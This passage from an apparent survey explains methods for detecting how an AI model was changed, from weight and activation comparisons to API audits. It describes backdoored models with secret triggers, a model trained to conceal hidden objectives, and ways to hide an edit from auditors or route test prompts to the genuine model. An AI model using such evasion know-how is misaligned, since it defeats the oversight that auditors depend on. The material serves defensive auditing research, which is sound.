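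Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, usually leaves a high-rank difference. In plain gradient descent, each training token contributes a rank-one adjustment, but a training run adds up millions of these adjustments, and they point in different directions. In the small example, fine-tuning might change the rows of W by (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank of the difference is two, the highest possible for a matrix of this size.

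A low rank doesn't prove ablation, because LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, restricts each difference to a low rank by design. But ablation also makes the columns of each difference multiples of one direction, r̂, which is the same in every matrix that the editor changed. In the example, the columns are (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4), which are 2 and 3 times r̂. An outsider could therefore recover the direction from the weights and check whether it controls refusal in the earlier version.

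This edit may be visible even without the earlier version. In the example, r̂ᵀW′ = (0, 0), so the edited matrix can no longer write along r̂. If all the matrices that write to the residual stream have no output along the same direction, ablation is the obvious explanation. In a real file, rounding makes the zeros approximate. Someone who wanted to hide the edit could also fine-tune the model afterwards, which would raise the rank of the difference between the two versions and make the edit harder to detect.

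### The largest directions of change

A high-rank difference contains too many directions to examine one by one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, concentrate on the largest. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the matrix's input and each u is a direction in its output, both of length 1. Each singular value σ is the size of its piece, and the pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The ablation example has one nonzero singular value, √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6, and its u is r̂ or −r̂.

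In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices that write to the residual stream. They run ordinary conversations through the later model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If the similarity for any token in a new input falls outside the recorded range, the method flags the input and widens the range. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as n grows.

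They tested this on models with a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In most of the nine set-ups, the method flagged 93–100% of the triggered answers and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. For one model, it caught only 67% of the triggered answers. The researchers attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The method did much better when they used other words.

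On five models backdoored through poisoned RLHF, the method flagged at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts. A leading detector that relies only on outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. That detector had done better in its creators' tests, where the ordinary prompts were short and simple, so the gap is partly due to the harder test here.

The directions also reveal some unlearning. The method flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of answers on the hazardous subjects that RMU had suppressed in another model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the later weights without subtracting the earlier ones, detection ranged from perfect to near random, depending on the model. This is good evidence that having the earlier version helps.

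For a more open-ended audit, they ran a million transcripts through the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 then summarised what the transcripts at the extremes of each direction had in common. The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the summaries for Llama, 5.4% for Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. "Emoji" appeared in 2.3% for Qwen and at most 0.2% for the others. Given 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's high rate is consistent with its many emoji directions, but OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having slightly fewer such directions. The number of directions on a subject is evidently only a rough guide to how much a model's behaviour changed.

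In another check, against OLMo's public training data, about 2–4% of the sampled examples had political content, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that training data on a subject may not change a model's behaviour, and they recommend judging whether a finding is right mainly by testing the model's behaviour.

### Describing two models with one set of features

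The meaning of a direction in the weights depends on which activations use it. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, compare the activations directly. They extend the sparse autoencoder to two models at once, such as a base model and its instruct, or "chat", version. Berg and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find deception features in Llama 3.3.

1. Both models read the same text. At one layer, the researchers record the residual-stream vectors h_base and h_chat.
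2. An encoder combines the two vectors into one set of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each f_j is the strength of feature j in this text. Most are zero, and both models share the same values.
3. Each feature has two decoder vectors, d_j,base and d_j,chat. Adding up f_j · d_j,base over all the features, plus a constant vector, gives an approximation of h_base. The other set of decoder vectors does the same for h_chat.

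Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to minimise a loss. In the original version, the loss for one text is

L = ½‖ε_base‖ + ½‖ε_chat‖ + μ · Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖).

Here ε_base and ε_chat are the errors, the parts of the real activations that the approximations miss, and the double bars stand for a vector's length (its norm). The last term is an L1 penalty with weight μ. Each active feature adds to the penalty in proportion to the feature's strength and the lengths of its decoder vectors.

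If a feature helps to describe only the chat model, its base decoder vector is useless and should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this with the relative norm difference:

Δ_norm = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖)).

Two vectors of equal length give 0.5. If the chat vector has length 2 and the base vector has length 0.1, the result is ½ · (1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" at 0.9 or above, "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" at 0.1 or below.

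### Features wrongly marked as new

Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can leave a feature with no base decoder vector even when the base model has that feature. The feature then looks like something fine-tuning created.

In what they call complete shrinkage, training reduces a feature's base vector to zero even though the feature is weakly present in the base model. Suppose that on some text the feature contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.5 to the base model's. Suppose also that the rest of the error in each model has length 10, at right angles to the feature, and that μ is 0.036, the value the team used for Llama 3.2 1B. For the chat model, including the feature lowers the error term by ½ · (√104 − 10) ≈ 0.099 and adds 0.036 × 2 = 0.072 to the sparsity penalty, so training keeps the vector. For the base model, including it lowers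 the error term by only ½ · (√100.25 − 10) ≈ 0.006 and adds 0.018 to the penalty. A shorter base vector would also add more to the penalty than it took off the error term, so training shrinks the vector to zero. The feature then counts as chat-only, although it is present in the base model at a quarter of its strength in the chat model.

The other fault, latent decoupling, splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose a shared feature has strength 2 and two decoder vectors of length 1. Its penalty is μ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4μ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with strength 2 and one decoder vector of length 1, have the same total penalty, μ × (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) = 4μ. Both versions describe the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared one.

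BatchTopK, a method from Bussmann and colleagues, drops the L1 penalty. For a batch of n texts, it ranks the feature strengths after scaling them by the lengths of the decoder vectors, keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. Shorter decoder vectors no longer reduce a penalty, so weak features in the base model can remain. A concept split into two features also takes up two of the n × k places, where a shared feature would take up one.

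To find out which chat-only features were false, the team took each feature's chat decoder vector and calculated how much of it best explained the base model's activations and how much best explained the chat model's. A ratio of base to chat near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both models have it equally. They applied this test separately to the crosscoder's approximations and to its errors, and counted ratios above 0.6 as false. Each row below compares a base model with its own instruct version:

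| Model | Crosscoder | "Chat-only" features | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13%) |

About half of the features that looked new in Llama 3.1 8B with an L1 crosscoder, and 58% of those in Llama 3.2 1B, were already in the base model. The BatchTopK counts are much more reliable, but they undercount what instruction tuning added. Minder and colleagues also counted all features with ratios under 0.2, regardless of decoder norm. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found 382 with the BatchTopK crosscoder and 234 with the L1 version. For Llama 3.2 1B, they found 137 with BatchTopK and 24 with L1. The number of new features depends heavily on how they are defined, so a count alone is weak evidence of how much a developer changed.

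In Gemma 2 2B, the model it studied most closely, the team used the BatchTopK crosscoder to find several chat-only features related to refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, and another to stereotypes but not to a question about building a bomb. A third feature responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much more weakly to "When are people scared?". Instruction tuning evidently gave this model a feature specific to questions about itself. That is relevant to the dispute over consciousness denials, though the feature alone doesn't show why the model answers as it does.

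### Activation differences on unrelated text

Training a crosscoder takes tens of millions of tokens of activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) tries a simpler method, subtracting one model's activations from the other's.

They collected 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six had learned to play a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had learned to express a love of cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

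The team ran each fine-tuned model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the passages. They turned these averages into words in two ways. Patchscope inserts the average difference into a model while it reads a short artificial prompt, and the next tokens it predicts hint at what the difference represents. Steering adds the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

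To measure how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the model had been trained to do. Another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. Roughly, a 2 meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and a 4 meant that it had also found several details. Other agents received no clues and could only question the two models.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
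|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Having the clues helped more than asking ten times as many questions. In a smaller test, the grades did not differ significantly when the fine-tuned model was compared with its base model instead of the instruct model it came from. The narrow training was therefore still visible among the changes made by instruction tuning.

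But the researchers present this result largely as a warning, because they suspect that the traces are an artefact of narrow training. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes even where they are irrelevant. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with those of its predecessor. The replacement worsened predictions of the training documents in all three models they tried and improved predictions of ordinary text in two, as one would expect from overfitting.

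The traces also faded when the team mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces dropped to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

Developers have ordinary reasons to mix their training data, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, and someone could also do so to hide a narrow change. The high success rates therefore apply to models that researchers have trained on one subject, and are little evidence about how well the methods would work on a commercial release. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that instruction tuning itself left minimal or no detectable traces of this kind.

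### Comparing scores for the next token

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for weaker signals at the very end of the network. Before a model assigns probabilities to the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. For a token v after a text x, they calculate

Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the earlier model.

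Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after some unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A user would still almost never see the word, but its logit would rise by about ln(100) ≈ 4.6 relative to the other tokens, which is easy to detect.

The simplest version of the method uses the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 passages of web text, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The tokens that appear on the most lists become the fingerprint of the fine-tuning. A second version uses non-negative matrix factorization to group tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. In a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python code, it produced one group of baking words in English and Chinese, one mainly of programming words, and one of capitalized word fragments that resembled the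 headings of the training documents.

Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment, varying the amount of ordinary text from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning data. At every mixture, their method found more relevant tokens than the activation-difference method, and the agent given those tokens scored higher. This weakens the earlier warning a little, because mixing hides much of the trace in the averaged activations but leaves some of it in the logits.

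Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The fingerprint included tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. However, Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of the beliefs they already had. In an audit for hidden objectives, the tokens would suggest where to look, but an auditor without such a list would still have to work out what the model had learned about "chocolate" or "math".

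The method requires the logits for the whole vocabulary, but not access to weights or activations, and both models must split text into the same tokens. Someone with two open-weight models from the same family can usually meet both conditions.

### Models with different architectures

A developer may also build a new version from scratch with a different design. Then there are no matching matrices to subtract, and the residual streams may have different numbers of entries. A crosscoder can still compare the two models, because it has separate decoder vectors for each, and these can differ in their number of entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use a crosscoder for such a comparison.

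They changed the design to find differences better. A standard crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because these reduce the errors for both models at once. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the features in advance into three groups, one shared and one for each model alone. A feature exclusive to one model cannot contribute to the other model's approximation. They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually mislabelled more features as exclusive. They accept this because missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one.

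The design forces the features in these groups to be exclusive, so a missing decoder vector is no longer evidence of exclusivity. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They steered one model with a feature and the other with the map's translation of that feature, then asked a language model how similarly the two behaved. If the two behaved very differently, the feature received the top exclusivity score of 5.

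A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B revealed a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Both features scored 5. Strengthening Qwen's feature made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer where the unsteered model had refused. Over 30 prompts, each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

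Researchers comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS that controlled copyright refusals. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. This is a better test of the method than the political features, which they had expected from previous work.

These successes were selected from the features marked as exclusive, most of which reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had to filter the features by their descriptions and then test the promising ones. The results also varied between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in every run, the American exceptionalism feature in most, and narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan less reliably. Failing to find a feature for some behaviour in one run is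 therefore poor evidence that the models don't differ in it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that in preliminary experiments the new design struggled to compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version, so it doesn't replace the ordinary crosscoder for closely related models.

### Broad training and rare inputs

Real post-training is hard to analyse with most of these methods because it covers many subjects at once. An average difference in activations can show that a model has a bias towards cakes. But if a developer adjusts a model's mathematics, tone, refusals and tool use together, the traces may be weak and spread over many directions.

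Crosscoders work better on broad changes, as the features for refusal and false information show, but they may miss smaller ones. Minder and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 2B's instruct version with a medical model derived from it, and a small reasoning model with a version trained with more reinforcement learning. By the decoder-norm rule, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no new features in either comparison. The L1 crosscoder found 246 in the first and 59 in the second, nearly all of them false. Fine-tuning may have added no new concepts and only changed how the models use old ones, or the crosscoders may have missed what was new.

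Comparing activations or logits can miss a change that appears only on rare inputs, because researchers have to run both models on some text, and a backdoor may do nothing until its trigger appears. In Zhong and Raghunathan's test of a poisoned model, a standard analysis of the activations clearly separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when 313 were included, but failed when 10 were. Kocher and colleagues likewise needed Spanish or multilingual text to find tokens related to a planted belief about Spanish answers.

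The best argument for starting with the weights is that they contain the change whether or not anyone supplies the trigger. A monitor based on the weight difference can flag a backdoor the first time someone uses it. But to identify the trigger beforehand, an auditor needs inputs that activate the suspicious direction, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their audit cannot find a backdoor if no transcript contains its trigger. An outsider may therefore be able to show that someone altered a model without knowing when the alteration will affect its behavior.

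### From a changed feature to a changed behaviour

A feature that differs between two versions may have little effect on how the later one behaves. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues added a set of chat features to the activations of the base version of Gemma 2 2B at one layer and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting probabilities and the chat model's own.

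Adding the more chat-specific half of the top-ranked BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens measured. Adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. This is direct evidence that the features the method ranks highest matter to the model's behaviour. Using everything the crosscoder had captured reduced the divergence by 78% over those tokens but by 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the crosscoder's errors contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did, so an accurate list of features can still leave out much of what changed.

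A feature can have a clear effect on a model's behavior without showing what the model knows. Weakening the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS from refusing, but in most cases the model then made up text instead of reproducing the protected work. The feature controlled the refusal, but finding it didn't show that the model could recite the work. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar point about features exclusive to one model. Llama may know the Chinese Communist Party's positions well, even though it has no direction that corresponds to Qwen's feature. A missing feature is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and the appearance of a new one doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned anything.

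Crosscoders also cannot distinguish a concept that the later model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now responds to different text. They do not show whether a developer intended the change or it was a side effect of the data.

Interpreting a difference also takes a lot of guesswork, since someone has to infer its meaning from lists of tokens or example texts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores whether a network trained to describe one model's activations in words can also describe the difference between two models. This works only if subtracting activations also subtracts their meanings, and if a network trained on the original model can still describe the fine-tuned model's activations.

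An outsider might be able to detect some changes without looking inside the models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model reading the answers of two Gemini versions did about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder.

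## The case that a change can be detected from outputs alone

People use a model for its answers, so a change that never affects an answer makes no difference to them. On this view, an outsider who suspects that someone has altered a model should send both versions the same prompts many times and compare the answers. Anyone who can send prompts can do this, even through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to a provider's computers) that gives no access to the model's weights or activations.

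Because a language model picks its words partly at random, one different answer is weak evidence that the model has been altered. The tester has to compare sets of answers from both versions and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

### A test for two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detection as a two-sample test. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the suspect model. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal for every tested prompt and every answer. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the observed answers would be too improbable under it.

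The test needs a measure of distance between two sets of texts. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two texts are. For one prompt,

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are answers from the reference model, q and q′ are answers from the suspect model, and E is an average. If the answers resemble others from the same model more than they resemble the other model's, the result is positive. If the two distributions are equal, it is zero on average. The kernel that worked best was simple. It counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, which amounts to the share of positions that match once scaled.

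Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "red fox" and "red hen", and the suspect model with "grey fox" and "grey hen".

- The two reference answers match in one position out of two, so they score 0.5. So do the two suspect answers.
- There are four pairs with one answer from each model. Two of them share an animal and score 0.5, and the other two score 0, so the average is 0.25.
- The estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

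To judge whether 0.5 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate. There are three ways to split these four answers into two pairs. Two of them give 0.5 and the third gives −1, so 0.5 is no evidence of a difference. With hundreds of answers there are far more possible splits, and a real difference gives a value that few of them reach.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured it on five instruct models, using copies they had quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a statistical pattern that helps a provider recognise its own text). They used 25 Wikipedia fragments as prompts for the model to continue, with an average of 10 answers per prompt. The median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though few users would care about that difference.

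The test also detected fine-tuning. After 42 small updates to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, its power was above 50%, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore doesn't always need to guess which subject the developer worked on. But these updates changed all the weights, and Gao and colleagues did not try an edit like directional ablation, which leaves most ordinary answers nearly unchanged. Detecting such an edit might take many more answers, or prompts that the original model refuses.

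The kernel can also miss differences because it compares texts one position at a time. If one model writes "red fox" or "grey hen" with equal probability, and another writes "red hen" or "grey fox" with equal probability, they never produce the same text. Yet the distance between them is zero, because both models use each word equally often in each position. Other kernels can detect any difference in principle, but they needed more answers in these experiments.

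### Auditing companies that serve Llama

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint was one company's service for one model, which was the 8- or 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers had a reliable reference. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights in at least half of ten repeated tests.

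Eleven endpoints failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider learned of the results before publication.

The choice of prompts affected which endpoints failed. The smaller models were tested on Wikipedia text, programming questions and general requests, and three of the eleven failing endpoints failed only on the latter two. The 70-billion-parameter models were tested only on Wikipedia text, so a fuller test might have found more failures among them.

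Failing the test means that an endpoint's answers differ from those of Meta's weights, but the company may still be using those weights. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's Llama 3 gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while the reference model's answers varied. A company could cause this without changing the weights by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Still, the difference was large. By the same measure, Perplexity's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

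*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to give access to official models. It identifies 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three found widespread differences in behaviour from the official services and, at some endpoints, signs that the model was not the one advertised.

A dishonest provider might notice that someone is sending the same prompt ten times and pass those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is harder to spot because it takes only one answer per prompt from the API. The tester generates about a hundred more answers with a local copy of the genuine model, then places the API's answer among them according to how highly the local model ranks its tokens. If the two models are the same, every position is equally likely.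 If the API's answers cluster at one end over many prompts, that suggests a substitute. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this test needs the reference model's logits, whereas Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples from the API and the reference model. Anyone with suitable hardware can get those logits for an open-weight model.

The same mathematics works for agents, which are models that act by choosing tools. In *AgentProv* (2026), the kernel is 1 if two runs of the same task lead to the same choice and 0 otherwise. The squared distance between two versions is then the sum of the squared differences in how often they make each choice. If one version searches the web in 70% of runs and reads a file in 30%, while another does each half the time, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

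### Checking a service every hour

Hundreds of long answers are too expensive for continuous monitoring. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request together with others. The researchers therefore repeat the request, average the values for each token, and calculate

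S = (1/n) · Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where ā_i and b̄_i are the averages for token i at two different times (or from two APIs), and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling the requests between the two groups again shows how large S can get by chance.

The study compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. Some copies were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, and others had weights removed or random noise added. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

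| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for log probabilities and the algebra questions overlap, so the clear advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. Log probabilities could reveal even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was harder for every method to detect, probably because it changes the weights so little. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

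Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, so a company can change what it serves under a model's name even when the published weights stay the same. The researchers wrote to some of the providers, but Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The threshold for flagging a change was strict, but without confirmation nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms.

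Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does without them by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely reply. Suppose the tie is exact and an update raises one token's logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability relative to the other rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of samples to detect. At temperature 0.01, the model divides the logits by 0.01 before turning them into probabilities, so the same update raises the token's relative probability to e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The researchers found border inputs easily for most of the endpoints they tested. They report that their method performs about as well as the best methods that use log probabilities, and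 costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

### How many prompts a specific question needs

A cheap test like this can show that something changed. An outsider who suspects a particular change, such as more frequent refusals, has to measure that behaviour directly, and this can take many more prompts. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of prompts for each version is roughly

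n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If the earlier version refuses 2% of harmless requests and the later one 5%, the tester needs n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.03², or about 585 prompts per version. The tester would expect around 12 refusals from the earlier version and 29 from the later one. Detecting a difference as large as the one Epifantsev and colleagues found between Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, about 1% against 10%, would take only about 100 prompts per model. These figures assume independent prompts. Asking 58 questions ten times each would provide less evidence than asking 585 different ones, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again.

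Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a model does something on 1 prompt in 10,000, the chance of missing it in n random prompts is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that must fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

A tester who stops at 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour. Seeing it once doesn't show that it is new, because the earlier version may produce it just as rarely. Even 30,000 prompts will miss a backdoor if none contains its trigger.

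### Asking a language model to describe the difference

These calculations assume that the tester already knows what to count. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes a way to find out. The researchers sent 1,000 real user prompts to the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and to a preview from September 2025. For each prompt, another language model listed the differences between the two answers. The researchers then grouped similar differences, had the language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

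A direct count confirmed that the preview formatted its answers more heavily than the stable version. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's, and equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, appeared in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%. Google had not documented either change.

The feature-based method in the same study runs both sets of answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often for one set. It needs no access to the internals of the models being compared. Its hypotheses were about as accurate as the language model's but more literal. For example, they described the vertical bars and hyphens that draw tables, while the language model's described tables that organise information. They also mentioned the extra mathematics explicitly, which the language model's only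 implied. A closely related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote and judged the hypotheses for both methods, so the direct count is better evidence than the accuracy scores.

The researchers also compared models that they knew had been fine-tuned on a narrow task. Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, but on those it always identified the right model. Only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because its responses to these prompts never stated the assumption. Different prompts might have revealed it, but a tester would have had to suspect the assumption to choose them.

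### Recognising an unlearned model from its answers

Some changes leave a recognizable pattern in a model's outputs. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) used two unlearning methods to make four instruct models forget the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. The methods were RMU, which scrambles the activations for that material, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the material like a rejected answer in DPO. The team trained a small classifier to tell an unlearned model's answers from the original's. Half of its training answers were to WMDP questions and half were to ordinary exam questions from MMLU.

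With NPO, the answers gave the model away almost every time, whatever the subject, because the method had damaged the model's answers in general. RMU was harder to detect. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on answers to new prompts, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model after RMU | Related questions (WMDP) | Unrelated exam questions (MMLU) | Unrelated chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
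| Qwen2.5 14B | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| Yi 34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |

Even a human reader can easily detect unlearning from answers to questions on related topics. Asked about plague, the unlearned Yi model produced disconnected words. On unrelated exam questions, detection accuracy for a fourth model, Zephyr 7B, was only 54%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% on unrelated prompts is therefore too high for RMU if the tester has only text. A classifier that used activations from the end of the network was close to perfect.

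Even 65% accuracy on a single answer could be useful, because a tester can collect many answers. If the classifier is right 65% of the time for each model, and its mistakes on different prompts are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers will be right more than 99% of the time.

However, the classifier learned from examples of the same model before and after unlearning, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Chen, Pal and colleagues also trained classifiers on one model's activations and tested them on another's. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 99%, and the classifier trained on Llama 3.1 did little better than guessing on the other three models. A classifier trained only on originals and unlearned versions might also mistake other kinds of fine-tuning for unlearning.

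### Mistaking a change of format for a lost ability

Detecting a change in a model's answers is easier than interpreting it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime and told it to think step by step. The first version of the paper reported a steep fall in accuracy, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

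But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version did the task well. They also criticised how Chen, Zaharia and Zou had measured a decline in programming. Code counted as a failure if it could not run exactly as the model returned it, so the June version's answers failed when it added text around the code, even if the code was correct.

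The revised paper includes 500 composites and still reports a fall, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the critics, because the two sets of composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, while the revised paper drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. Someone who called these composite and every other number prime would get all the primes and about two-thirds of the composites right, for a score of about 84%. The March version may not have worked this way, but its score isn't evidence that it could do anything harder.

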